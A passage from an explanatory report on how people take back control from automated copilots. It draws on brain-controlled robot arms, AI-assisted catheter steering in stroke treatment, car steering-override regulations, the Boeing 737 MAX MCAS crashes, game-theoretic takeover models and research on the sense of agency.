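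Swapping the signal partway through the movement is likely to work less well than swapping it at the start. In training, the signal stayed constant throughout each demonstration, so there were no examples of the arm close to the red cube while the signal indicated the blue one. The scenes are also balanced only at the beginning. Once the arm is well on its way, its position reveals the target, and the policy can learn to continue towards the nearest cube without using the signal. This would be another form of the loop in which a robot uses its own movement as evidence of what the user wants.

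Policies that take written instructions get worse at switching tasks as the movement goes on. In one of the simulated tests in *DeRail* (2026), π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of attempts when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but in only 34.4% when it changed after 25. On a real arm, a related policy told to switch between a red and a blue block picked up the newly named block in 14 of 40 attempts when the change came at step 20, and in 8 of 40 at step 30. In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a new instruction changes the policy's next movements. In all three policies they examined, the effect shrank to between a tenth and a hundredth of its initial size before the hand touched the object.

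Experimenters could swap the brain signal at several points, such as halfway to the cube, just above it and after the gripper has closed. They should record which cube the robot finally lifts, how long the arm takes to turn and whether it disturbs the first cube on the way. In some trials, they should swap in a different recording for the same cube, to check whether changing the recording is itself disruptive. There should always be a cube in the new direction, so that every trial is informative.

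When the instruction changes, *DeRail* discards the movements the policy has already planned. A test of an override should also include trials that keep these movements, because a real user might have to wait for them to finish, which could take half a second in the present system.

Recordings of real changes of goal also exist. In *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task*, Ames, Ryu and Shenoy (2019) trained two monkeys to reach for a target that sometimes jumped to a new place just before the hand moved. If the jump came very late, the monkeys set off towards the old place and corrected the reach on the way. With about 160 milliseconds' warning, they nearly always set off towards the new one. An encoder that needs a full second of activity would respond much more slowly, because just after a jump most of that second still reflects the old target.

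Stopping needs its own test. None of the encoder's seven directions means "stay still", so a user who wants the arm to freeze has no suitable signal to send. Adding a stop signal may not be enough. *DeRail* describes a policy that, even after extra training on the instruction "remain still", often went on to grasp an object if the gripper was already close to it when the instruction came.

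## Clinicians steering a catheter with an autonomous copilot

Clinicians who steer a wire through blood vessels by remote control can have a button that runs the copilot only while they hold it down, whereas the brain-controlled arm had no signal for stopping. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) compared this button with several other ways of dividing control, using a robot and a 3D-printed model of one patient's arteries.

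The procedure here is mechanical thrombectomy, which removes a clot from a large artery after a stroke. The clinician threads a thin guidewire through the arteries towards the brain and slides a catheter, a hollow tube, along it. Few people can do this. Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics*, report that 3.1% of people admitted with a stroke in the United Kingdom received the treatment in 2023, although 10% were eligible. A robot could let a specialist operate from another hospital, and a copilot might let less specialised clinicians do some of the work.

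The wire has only two movements, and *Advancements and challenges in autonomous endovascular interventional robotics* describes them by how they feel to the hand. Pushing the wire between thumb and finger advances it (translation). Rubbing thumb and finger together rolls it (rotation), which points its bent tip at one branch or another. At a fork, the clinician turns the tip first and then pushes. If the clinician pushes too early, the wire goes wherever the tip is pointing, and the clinician has to pull it back and try again.

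### Who pushes and who turns

The participants sat in a control room with an X-ray video of the model and a handle they could push and twist like a wire. They started in the aortic arch, the large curved artery above the heart, and had 240 seconds to reach either the internal or the external carotid artery on the right. The route has two difficult forks. At the first, the wire tends to slip into the subclavian artery, which leads to the arm. At the second, the common carotid divides into the internal and external branches. The copilot was a neural network trained on the route by reinforcement learning in simulation. It received the position of the wire's tip from the X-ray images.

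| Mode | Who turns the wire | Who pushes it | How the clinician can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Clinician, by hand | Clinician, by hand | Already in full control |
| Direct robot control | Clinician | Clinician | Already in full control |
| AI advice | Clinician | Clinician | Ignore the advice on the screen |
| AI translation | Clinician | Copilot | Turn the tip, but not hold the wire back |
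| AI rotation | Copilot | Clinician | Stop pushing, or pull back |
| Full copilot, preset section | Copilot from the aortic arch to the common carotid | Same as for turning | Let go of the button |
| Full copilot, operator-chosen sections | Copilot while the clinician holds the button | Same as for turning | Let go of the button |
| Full autonomy | Copilot | Copilot | No clinician takes part |

Bowman and Zhang gave each dimension of a robot arm its own weight, α. AI translation and AI rotation are an extreme case of this, with α at 1 for one movement and 0 for the other. In the full copilot modes, both weights are 1 while the button is down and 0 when it is up. Releasing the button therefore takes control away from the copilot, whereas releasing the joystick in *SAPS* handed the arm to the policy.

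Releasing the button gives the clinician control of both movements at once, and with AI rotation the clinician controls the push throughout. But the wire stays where the copilot left it, and some participants complained of extra work to recover it from a bad position. They also noticed a delay between moving the handle and seeing the wire move, especially during rotation, and the handle's short travel limited how far one stroke could move the wire.

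A clinician who takes back control also has to steer with a robot handle, which is harder to use than the wire itself. In the model arteries, the median successful run took 29.5 seconds by hand and 64.4 seconds with direct robot control. *Manual, Joystick, or Haptic Control?* (Jackson, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) had found a larger gap with the same kind of handle on a longer route that also involved a catheter. Ten specialists averaged 47.7 seconds by hand, 248.7 with a handle that pushed back against their fingers, and 392.6 with a game controller.

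### What the participants achieved

The thirteen participants were ten specialists in treating the brain's blood vessels, one trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students. Each did six runs by hand, six with direct robot control, six with the full copilot (both versions together) and four in each of the other assisted modes. The copilot also did 200 runs alone. The usability scores and rankings below come from the 11 participants with a background in interventional radiology.

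| Mode | Success rate | Mean usability (0 to 100) | Mean rank (1 is best) | Ranked first / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100% | not rated | 1.64 | 8 / 0 |
| Direct robot control | 95% | 74.8 | 3.00 | 0 / 0 |
| Full copilot | 92% preset, 97% operator-chosen | 73.4 | 3.09 | 2 / 1 |
| AI rotation | 92% to 97% | 73.6 | 4.09 | 0 / 0 |
| AI advice | 92% to 97% | 53.4 | 4.18 | 1 / 4 |
| AI translation | 38% | 53.6 | 5.00 | 0 / 6 |
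| Full autonomy | 23% | not rated | not ranked | not ranked |

The copilot succeeded in 81% of runs in simulation but only 23% on the physical model. Autonomous agents can do better on a physical model. *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) describes one that steered a wire and a catheter to the right internal carotid in 80% of trials, though it failed on the left side.

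Fischer and colleagues emphasise that clinicians with the copilot did about four times as well as the copilot alone. This holds for every assisted mode except AI translation. But clinicians using the robot without the copilot did just as well, so the copilot added nothing measurable to their success. The median time was 72.2 seconds with the full copilot and 85.2 with AI rotation, and no assisted mode was significantly faster or slower than direct robot control. Clinicians always did the manual runs last, so practice may explain some of the advantage of manual control.

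The errors are more useful for judging overrides. Fischer and colleagues counted an error whenever the wire probed or entered a wrong branch or overshot towards the heart. They analysed errors only in successful runs, so someone had corrected each one. The median was one error per run, both with direct robot control and with the full copilot. The copilot alone never recovered from an error, so every autonomous run that contained one failed. Clinicians could evidently correct errors that the copilot would have left uncorrected, although the counts don't separate the copilot's errors from the clinicians' own.

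Workload was lowest with the full copilot and highest with AI translation, which scored 3.73 out of 5 for effort and 3.00 for frustration. No two modes differed statistically significantly in workload after correction for multiple comparisons. Usability differed significantly only between AI translation and the full copilot.

### Why the two split modes differed

In both AI translation and AI rotation, the clinician controlled one movement and the same copilot controlled the other. AI translation succeeded in 38% of runs, while AI rotation succeeded in more than 90%. Six of the 11 clinicians ranked AI translation last, and none ranked AI rotation last.

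Fischer and colleagues point out that they had optimised the copilot to navigate alone. It chose its movements without regard to what the clinician was trying to do, so the clinician had to do all the adapting. With AI translation, it could push the wire forward before the clinician had finished turning the tip. It also tended to shuffle the wire back and forth and roll it repeatedly to find a good position before advancing, which made the problem worse. These movements spoiled AI advice too, because the screen displayed each one as a recommendation, and several participants seem to have given up following them.

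The copilot did not adjust to the clinician in either split mode, which explains why both were awkward but not why they differed. The difference probably comes from the movements themselves. With AI rotation, the clinician could stop before a fork, wait until the tip pointed the right way and then push, because a wire that turns without advancing stays in the same artery. With AI translation, the copilot could advance the wire while it pointed the wrong way, sending it into the wrong artery. The failures in this mode came when the copilot trapped the wire in a wrong branch. Getting out required pulling back, and the clinician could only turn the wire. The override was therefore nominal, since the clinician's real control over rotation could not undo the mistake.

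The handle may also have contributed to the gap. Participants found the delay worst when turning the wire, and AI translation left the turning to them. Several thought the copilot was better at turning than they were. An experiment with a more responsive handle, or with a copilot that had trained alongside a simulated clinician, could show how much of the gap remains.

Dividing a surgical tool's movements between human and robot is an old idea. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) defines shared control in surgery as the human and the robot controlling different motions of the tool at the same time. *Review of robotic systems for thoracoabdominal puncture interventional surgery* mentions a needle-steering method in which the physician sets the insertion speed while the machine guides the tip, the same division as in AI rotation.

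With AI rotation, however, the clinician can refuse a branch but can't choose one, so waiting doesn't help if the copilot never turns the tip towards the right artery. *AI co-pilot bronchoscope robot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different division of work for a flexible camera that a doctor steers through the lungs. The doctor gives one of five commands (up, down, left, right or forward), and a learned policy combines it with the camera image to decide how to bend the tip. The doctor can therefore ask for a particular airway while the policy keeps the tip away from the walls.

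The doctor's command reaches the steering only through the policy, and part of the training could weaken the command's effect. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the commands whenever the simulated tip was less than a millimetre from the wall. This should make the policy cope better with a novice's mistakes there, but it could also train the policy to give less weight to commands from a doctor who is deliberately steering towards something on the wall.

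### Whether delegation keeps more authority

The robotic mode with the highest success rate let operators choose the sections where the copilot took full control, and participants particularly liked deciding when to use it. This suggests that clinicians may keep more usable authority by handing over control completely for a while than by sharing it throughout.

Participants most often used the button to switch the copilot on at the start, in the aortic arch, and again near the fork with the subclavian artery, frequently after failing to get past it themselves. They switched it off near the same fork, including just inside the subclavian. When the target was the external carotid, many also switched it off in the internal carotid, which was the wrong branch. Fischer and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians used the copilot when it seemed helpful and stopped it when it went the wrong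 way.

AI rotation shares control continuously, and its success rate and usability were close to those of the full copilot. Continuous sharing did badly only when the copilot controlled the push. The clinician could stop the wire from advancing and pull it back in every mode that succeeded more than 90% of the time, but not in AI translation or full autonomy. This difference accounts for the results better than the distinction between delegating and sharing control, although it emerged after the fact from a handful of modes.

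There is even less evidence that it matters who sets the limits. If participants divided their six full-copilot runs equally between the two versions, the success rates of 97% and 92% correspond to 38 and 36 successes out of 39, a difference of two runs. In one of the failures with the preset section, the copilot pulled the wire back out of the scene. The two versions differed little in the workload analysis, and the usability scores and rankings combine them. Usability scores for the full copilot ranged from 22.5 to 100, and the two people who ranked it first and the one who ranked it last were all senior consultants.

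A high success rate with operator-chosen sections is also weak evidence that operators had authority over the copilot, because they could do most of the steering themselves. A participant who tried the copilot for a few seconds and then finished alone would count as a success for the mode.

Delegation should still have an advantage over AI rotation if the clinician and the copilot are steering for different arteries. A clinician who lets go of the button can take the wire into either carotid, while one who controls only the push depends on the copilot to turn the tip. The experiment couldn't test this because both were always supposed to steer for the same artery, so their actions conflicted only when one of them made a mistake.

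The main outcomes didn't measure overrides directly either. Success, time and errors all combine the effects of the clinician's corrections with those of ordinary steering. The map of where clinicians switched off the copilot is a more direct measure, but it doesn't show how long the copilot had been going wrong before then, or how long the wire took to get back on course. Many of those points were already inside a wrong branch, so clinicians were often correcting a mistake rather than preventing one. Fischer and colleagues suggest displaying the copilot's intended movement or its confidence, which might let clinicians switch it off sooner.

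### From the model to patients

In a plastic artery, a late override only causes a delay. A wire that enters the subclavian, backs out and reaches the carotid within 240 seconds counts as a success. In a patient, the same detour could damage the vessel wall, and taking back control afterwards would not repair it.

The vessel model had no blood flow or pulse, and participants noted that it lacked the stretch, friction and smaller branches of real vessels. It also represented only one patient's anatomy. These limitations could affect how well the copilot navigates and how easily a clinician can pull the wire back.

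The small number of runs is another limit. Robertshaw and colleagues put the rate of vessel perforation during thrombectomy at about 1%. At that rate, 39 procedures in real patients would probably produce no perforations, so a comparison of this size could not distinguish a safe mode from one that doubled the risk.

Measuring the force on the vessel walls might give an earlier warning. Jackson and colleagues put sensors in their model and found average peak forces of 0.003 newtons by hand and 0.007 with the robot, far below the roughly 0.7 newtons a needle needs to puncture a vessel. They concluded that all their controllers were safe. However, each sensor was uncertain by 0.028 newtons, several times either average, and a puncture threshold doesn't cover other injuries, such as tearing the vessel's lining or dislodging part of a clot. Robertshaw and colleagues consider it urgent to find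 out how forces in a model relate to complications in patients.

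## Taking control back in cars and aircraft

Drivers and pilots often have to take control back from a machine that is still acting. They can overpower it, correct it each time it acts, or switch it off. A driver may be strong enough to overpower a steering motor but still act too late. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly corrected an automatic system, which stopped each time, but both aircraft crashed.

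### Two torques on one steering wheel

In many cars with steering assistance, an electric motor turns the same steering system as the driver's hands, so the torques (turning forces) from the driver and the motor add up. A simple model treats the motor as a spring that pulls the wheel towards the copilot's target angle. To hold the wheel at a different angle, the driver must apply a torque equal to the spring's stiffness times the difference between the two angles.

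Suppose the stiffness is 0.5 newton-metres per degree. The copilot is steering straight ahead, and the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees to the left to avoid something in the road. The driver must apply 0.5 × 10 = 5 newton-metres of torque to overcome the copilot. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, that is a force of about 26 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of 2.7 kg. The tyres also resist, as they would without a copilot.

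The driver has to keep applying this force for as long as the deviation lasts. If the motor has a maximum torque, the force stops growing once the motor reaches it. A driver never needs more than 16 newtons to hold off a motor limited to 3 newton-metres, however far they turn the wheel.

The driver's arms also behave somewhat like a spring, which pulls the wheel towards the angle the driver wants. The wheel settles at

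(driver's stiffness × driver's angle + motor's stiffness × motor's angle) / (sum of the two stiffnesses)

This has the same form as a blended command, where α is the motor's share of the total stiffness, except that the driver can change α by tensing their arms. If the arms are as stiff as the motor, a driver who aims for 10 degrees gets 5. If the driver tenses them to four times the motor's stiffness, α falls to 0.2 and the wheel turns 8 degrees. The driver also feels the disagreement through the wheel, whereas someone using an ordinary joystick has to see it in the robot's movement.

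A driver who overpowers the motor will overshoot if it suddenly stops resisting. To hold the wheel at 10 degrees with the stiffer arms, the driver has to aim for 12.5. Without the motor's resistance, the wheel moves to 12.5 degrees, a quarter more than the driver wanted, before they can relax.

### The 50-newton limit

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for driving. Its original text, published on EUR-Lex, requires any steering input by the driver to override the steering assistance, and the effort needed "shall not exceed 50 N". The amended 01 series, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), keeps this limit. The older Regulation 79, on steering equipment, sets the same limit for emergency steering functions, according to an amendment from UNECE, the UN body that administers these rules.

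The 26 newtons in the example is just over half the 50-newton limit. On the same wheel, 50 newtons corresponds to 9.5 newton-metres, so a motor with this stiffness would reach the limit at a deviation of 19 degrees. A motor almost twice as stiff would reach it at 10 degrees.

The limit covers how hard a driver must push to override the system, but not how long the driver may have to keep pushing. It is the same for every driver, including one with weak hands. The regulation partly addresses duration by giving the driver's input priority for as long as the override lasts. A copilot that kept pulling at 49 newtons throughout a long bend would fit badly with that requirement, even though it stayed under the limit.

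The countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations adopted another series of amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

### How much time the driver has

A driver also has to push soon enough. The original text of Regulation 171 limits how abruptly the system may steer by letting sideways acceleration build up by no more than 5 m/s² per second, averaged over half a second. For ordinary lane keeping in a car, that acceleration may normally reach 3 m/s².

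If a copilot wrongly steers out of a straight lane as sharply as these limits allow, the car moves about 0.8 m sideways in the first second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side, so it reaches the lane marking at about that time. Even a driver who needs only 26 newtons has to notice the error and begin to push within that second.

The regulation allows much more time before the system must warn an inattentive driver. Under the original text, the system must tell drivers to look at the road once they have looked away for five seconds. It must strengthen the warning within another three seconds, and tell the driver to take direct control within five seconds after that. These limits total 13 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 390 m. The system must also warn drivers once their hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if it can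 confirm that they are watching the road.

The regulation also requires, in general terms, that drivers be able to control whatever the system does, allowing for their reaction time. Manufacturers can meet this requirement by limiting the steering output or monitoring the driver more closely. But whether a driver can react in time depends on what they were doing just before the error, so a test with an alert driver who expects a fault will overestimate drivers' ability to react in time.

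Advance notice helps when the copilot is about to start something new. For lane changes and other manoeuvres that the system initiates, the original text specified at least three seconds' notice where possible. The 01 series instead specifies enough time for drivers to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic, and allows less if a collision is imminent. This suits complicated junctions better, since three seconds may be too short there, but it is harder to check than a fixed number.

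### Drivers who saw the hazard and did not act

In an older version of Regulation 79 on EUR-Lex, the driver can override steering assistance at any time "by deliberate action", so the driver has to realise that action is necessary. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track with 76 people in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. After a period with a highly reliable assistance system, the drivers came upon a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their lane that the system did not avoid. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

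The drivers had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Those who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the object. The copilot's error was to carry on, so they had no wrong steering torque to fight. That may be harder to notice than a tug on the wheel, because the car does nothing unusual until it is nearly too late.

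The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found a similar pattern in real crashes when it closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. Autopilot uses learned models to interpret its camera images. NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered late, or not at all.

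These figures can't give a failure rate, because NHTSA was examining crashes and so did not count drivers who corrected Autopilot in time. They do show that having time to react and a working brake pedal was not enough for the drivers who crashed.

NHTSA also counted 111 crashes in which the car left the road after the driver's own inputs had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Lowering the force needed to override the steering would make deliberate overrides easier but accidental ones more common, and an accidental override can leave nobody steering unless the car makes the change of control obvious.

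In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires driver supervision. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights or into the wrong lane, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. These reports were grounds for an investigation and not yet findings, but the complaints point to a problem that a force limit doesn't address. A driver approaching a red light can't tell whether the copilot will brake late or not at all, and may already be in the junction by the time they find out.

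### Correcting a system that starts again

Some overrides end when the driver stops acting. Under the original text of Regulation 171, a driver who braked harder than the system took control of the speed, and the system could resume only after a separate action by the driver. The 01 series relaxes this rule and lets the system resume by itself if the braking reduces the speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds. The system may then accelerate gradually back to its current maximum speed.

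Slowing by 30 km/h in two seconds means braking at about 4.2 m/s², which is harder than most everyday braking. The system can therefore speed up again after most ordinary uses of the brake. This is convenient if the driver was only making room for another car. But if the driver slows from 100 to 80 km/h because someone is walking close to the road, and the copilot hasn't detected the person, it may accelerate while the person is still ahead, and the driver has to brake again.

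Steering overrides are more lasting in one respect, because under the 01 series a driver's steering ends a lane change or other manoeuvre unless it supports the manoeuvre or makes only a minor correction. The system therefore has to distinguish a minor correction from the start of an attempt to stop the manoeuvre, much as a robot arm has to distinguish a deliberate push from noise.

The driver can also switch the whole system off at any time. After that, the car is not allowed to automatically start another system that provides continuous steering or speed control. Switching the system off is the most reliable way to make an override last, but the driver loses all assistance at once and has to be ready to drive without it.

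### How MCAS undid the pilots' corrections

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX was conventional software that followed a fixed rule, not a learned system. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave a false reading.

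MCAS is a useful comparison because the pilots had an override that worked immediately. Pressing the electric trim switches on the control column moved the stabiliser the other way and interrupted MCAS. But if the sensor reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again. It could run for more than nine seconds at a time.

Pulling the column back was less effective. On earlier 737s, this stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose further down, but Boeing had designed that protection to switch off whenever MCAS was active. When the pilots pulled back, they moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser, while MCAS kept tilting the stabiliser itself.

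The first accident was Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. MCAS activated more than 20 times during the flight. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up and kept the aircraft under control for several minutes. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter trim inputs didn't fully undo each activation. The stabiliser moved further nose-down, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

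The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They overrode MCAS for the rest of the flight by cutting the electric power to the stabiliser, and reached their destination by adjusting it with a hand-turned wheel.

In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019) includes the stabiliser's position after each action, in units where a lower number means more nose-down:

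| Action | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS runs for nine seconds | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Pilots use the trim switches | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| MCAS starts again about five seconds later | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Pilots use the trim switches | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Pilots cut the electric power, and a third MCAS command has no effect | 2.3 | about 2.1 after a slow drift |
| Pilots briefly use the trim switches again | 2.1 | 2.3 |
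| MCAS starts again about five seconds later | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The pilots moved the stabiliser in the right direction every time they used the switches, but in total they moved it 2.4 units nose-up while MCAS moved it 5.8 units nose-down. To keep up, they would have had to undo each MCAS activation completely while also dealing with false warnings and unreliable speed and altitude readings.

Cutting the power stopped MCAS, but also disabled the trim switches. The pilots then had only the hand-turned wheel to correct the stabiliser, which was still far too nose-down. The first officer tried the wheel and told the captain that it wasn't working. The engines had stayed near take-off power, so the aircraft was flying very fast, and the air forces on the tail grow with the square of the speed. The pilots were also pulling hard on the column to keep the nose up, which added to the load on the mechanism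 the wheel had to turn. Easing off the column would have reduced this load, but the nose would have dropped when the aircraft was already close to the ground.

The short trim inputs near the end of the flight would have needed electric power, so the pilots had probably switched it back on. This also gave control back to MCAS, the automatic system they were trying to stop, because they had no way to restore their own electric trim without it.

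According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review of the aircraft, Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't counter it with the column. The last two changes help even if both sensors are wrong, because the pilots can still correct the movement and a single correction lasts.

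### When a takeover is worth its cost

Two papers from August 2026 treat override as a decision that carries a penalty. In each paper, either the human or the machine has complete control at any moment, and both act to minimize the same total penalty, which might include a car's distance from the centre of its lane and the steering effort. When the human tries to take over from the machine, the attempt succeeds with probability p.

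Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, derive when the human should try. Let D be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the human. An attempt costs the human h, for example in attention. If the machine also asks to hand over, the transfer is certain but costs a further a. Compared with a human who is already in control, the options cost:

- leave the machine in control: D
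- attempt an override alone: h + (1 − p)D
- agree on a handover: h + a

Overriding alone is cheaper than leaving the machine in control if pD is greater than h, or D is greater than h/p. This makes sense because a person who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, at a cost of h each. Overriding alone is cheaper than an agreed handover if (1 − p)D is less than a. Both can be true only if

p > h/(h + a)

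In the companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan set h to 0.3 and a to 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.6. Suppose D is 0.6:

| Option | Cost if p = 0.8 | Cost if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attempt an override alone | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agree on a handover | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At p = 0.8, the human should override alone, but at p = 0.5 an agreed handover is better. The threshold therefore marks where an override can be better than both alternatives, including an agreed handover.

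A copilot that is confidently wrong can't be expected to agree. If agreement isn't an option, an override is worthwhile whenever p is greater than h/D. If D is 2, a chance of just over 0.15 is enough. The threshold of 0.6 would be misleading here, because it doesn't depend on how badly the machine is doing.

The published switching rule also has a problem below the threshold, because it leaves the machine in control until D reaches h/p. If p is 0.3, that threshold is 1.0, but an agreed handover has a penalty of only 0.5, so it is already the better choice at D = 0.8, for example. The proof covers only what either party would gain by acting alone, although both could gain by agreeing to a handover.

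### Results with simulated people

*Flip-Team* tests the rule on a simulated car keeping to its lane at 15 metres per second. With the rule, the largest possible cost for a given size of initial error was 18.65% lower than with the machine always in control. Leaving the human always in control reduced it by 17.64%, so switching added only about one percentage point. In this example p is 0.6, below the threshold of 0.67 that follows from the takeover costs, so an override by the human alone was never the best option, and any worthwhile transfer to the human had to be an agreed handover.

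In another example, where the threshold was 0.636, Banik and Hovakimyan varied p. Overriding alone became worthwhile only at around p = 0.68, because the range of suitable values of D is very narrow just above the threshold. At p = 0.9, overriding alone was the best choice in 32 of 40 time steps.

In the companion paper, a drone starts too high and has to descend to a set altitude. The switching rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for the human alone and 45.6 for the machine alone. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simple rule that gave the human control whenever the error was large did worst, at 55.3, because it did not account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human would not take over.

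The drone results are also hard to reconcile with the threshold. Banik and Hovakimyan report that under the best policy, the human requests an override early in the descent whenever the machine is in control. But p is 0.3 for the first nine steps, half of what the theorem requires. The derivation of h/p is sound, but the reported savings need checking before anyone relies on them.

### What the models assume about readiness

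The two papers use the same equations but define p differently. In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an attempt to take control succeeds, which might depend on delays in the controls or on the arbitration rule. In the companion paper, p is the chance that the person uses their authority. The equations fit the first meaning better because they include the full cost h even when control doesn't change hands, and someone who never tried to take control would not have spent that effort.

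A single p also doesn't show which remedy is needed. If drivers try to steer but the motor overpowers them, the designer should make the motor weaker. If they never try because they trust the car, a weaker motor won't help. The companion paper suggests estimating p by counting how often people override when they have the opportunity, but this would give a low value for a driver whose car rarely needs correcting. The paper also suggests that people who override often may need to trust the machine more, but their machine may often be wrong.

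The models also make optimistic assumptions about how quickly people can take over. Each time step in the drone simulation lasts a tenth of a second and gives the person a new chance to take over. If they kept trying, a person with p = 0.3, which the paper calls low engagement, would take over after a third of a second on average and would have a 97% chance of doing so within one second.

The drivers on the test track were far from this. Suppose they each had five seconds to react, with the same chance p of reacting in every tenth of a second. A p of only about 0.025 would leave 28% of them still not reacting at the end. This model is too simple because it assumes that each tenth of a second is independent of the last. A driver who hasn't recognised a hazard in one tenth of a second is unlikely to recognise it in the next, since a mistaken expectation can last until the crash.

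The simulated human steers with full skill immediately after taking over. The cost h can represent the effort of switching, but it doesn't make the person's first corrections any worse. The crew of flight 302 took over an aircraft that was already so badly out of trim that the remaining control was too heavy to use.

Finally, both models assume that the human and the machine have the same goals. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), an earlier version of the work, includes a variant for goals that partly differ. If a driver overrides the copilot to take a different exit, the override may not improve anything the copilot measures. When D includes only the copilot's criteria for good driving, the calculation can therefore weigh against an override that the driver has good reason to want.

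## Feeling in control and being in control

Some of the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment didn't notice when the robot took over. Because users can't always tell when a copilot has taken over, designers can't test an override just by asking people whether they felt in control.

Psychologists call a person's experience of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review by Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), distinguishes the feeling of agency, which comes before any reflection, from the judgement of agency, which is the conclusion a person reaches about who did something. Researchers usually study the judgement with ratings, and the feeling with a distortion in time perception called intentional binding.

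### How well ratings track control

Researchers collect ratings of how much control people feel by asking whether, or how strongly, they agree with a statement such as "I felt as if I was controlling the cursor I saw on the screen". Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) used this statement with 15 participants in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*. On each trial, participants followed a cue to imagine clasping their left or right hand, and a decoder turned their brain signals (EEG) into cursor movement. They then answered yes or no to the statement.

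The experimenters sometimes altered the link between the brain signal and the cursor. When they left it unaltered, participants in the first study claimed control in 84% of trials. This fell to 58% with a delay of 3.75 seconds. A second study found that delays of up to one second made no measurable difference. When the experimenters reversed the cursor's direction, participants claimed control in 20% to 34% of trials.

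In some trials, the cursor moved at random, regardless of the brain signal. Participants still claimed control in 39% of these trials on average, though individuals varied widely. The decoder read the cued direction from their brain signals about 80% of the time, as in the other trials, so they were still trying to move the cursor.

The best predictor of participants' answers was how often the cursor moved in the cued direction. They were as likely to say yes as no when it moved in that direction about 62% to 68% of the time. Decoding accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. Even reversing the cursor could therefore increase the sense of agency, if the decoder was misreading the person and the reversal sent the cursor in the cued direction.

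Participants claimed control in 84% of the trials in which the cursor followed their brain signals, and wrongly denied it in the other 16%. They also claimed control in 39% of the trials in which the cursor moved at random. If the two kinds of trial were equally common, a participant who claimed control would be right about 68% of the time. A copilot would probably be harder to detect than random movement, because it would move the cursor steadily towards a likely goal.

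Evans and colleagues note that people with more practice might rely less on what they see. Their participants had trained for only a few short blocks, and the experimenters had excluded anyone who couldn't learn to move the cursor reliably.

### Timing an act and its effect

Researchers use intentional binding to measure people's feeling of control without asking them about it. If someone presses a button and hears a beep a quarter of a second later, they tend to perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier. When a machine moves their finger instead, the interval between the movement and the beep tends to seem longer than it was.

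Coyle, Moore and colleagues, in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, describe two ways to measure the sense of agency. In the first, participants watch a clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds, and report where the hand was when they pressed a button or when they heard the beep it caused. The researchers then subtract the errors people make when they press without causing a beep, or hear a beep without pressing. When the beep came 250 milliseconds after the press, 18 people perceived the press 7 milliseconds late and the beep 36 milliseconds early, so the interval seemed 43 milliseconds shorter than it was. When they caused the beep by tapping their own arm, it seemed 109 milliseconds shorter, which Coyle and colleagues interpret as a stronger sense of agency.

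The second way is to ask people to estimate the interval. This is less robust but leaves their eyes free for the task. Coyle and colleagues used it to study assisted pointing. Twenty-four people chose one of two targets and clicked on it with a mouse, while an algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearer target. With mild and medium help, the pointer moved only while the person moved the mouse. With high help, it went to a target by itself once it had left the starting area. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after the click.

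| Help from the computer | Mean error in the estimated interval |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
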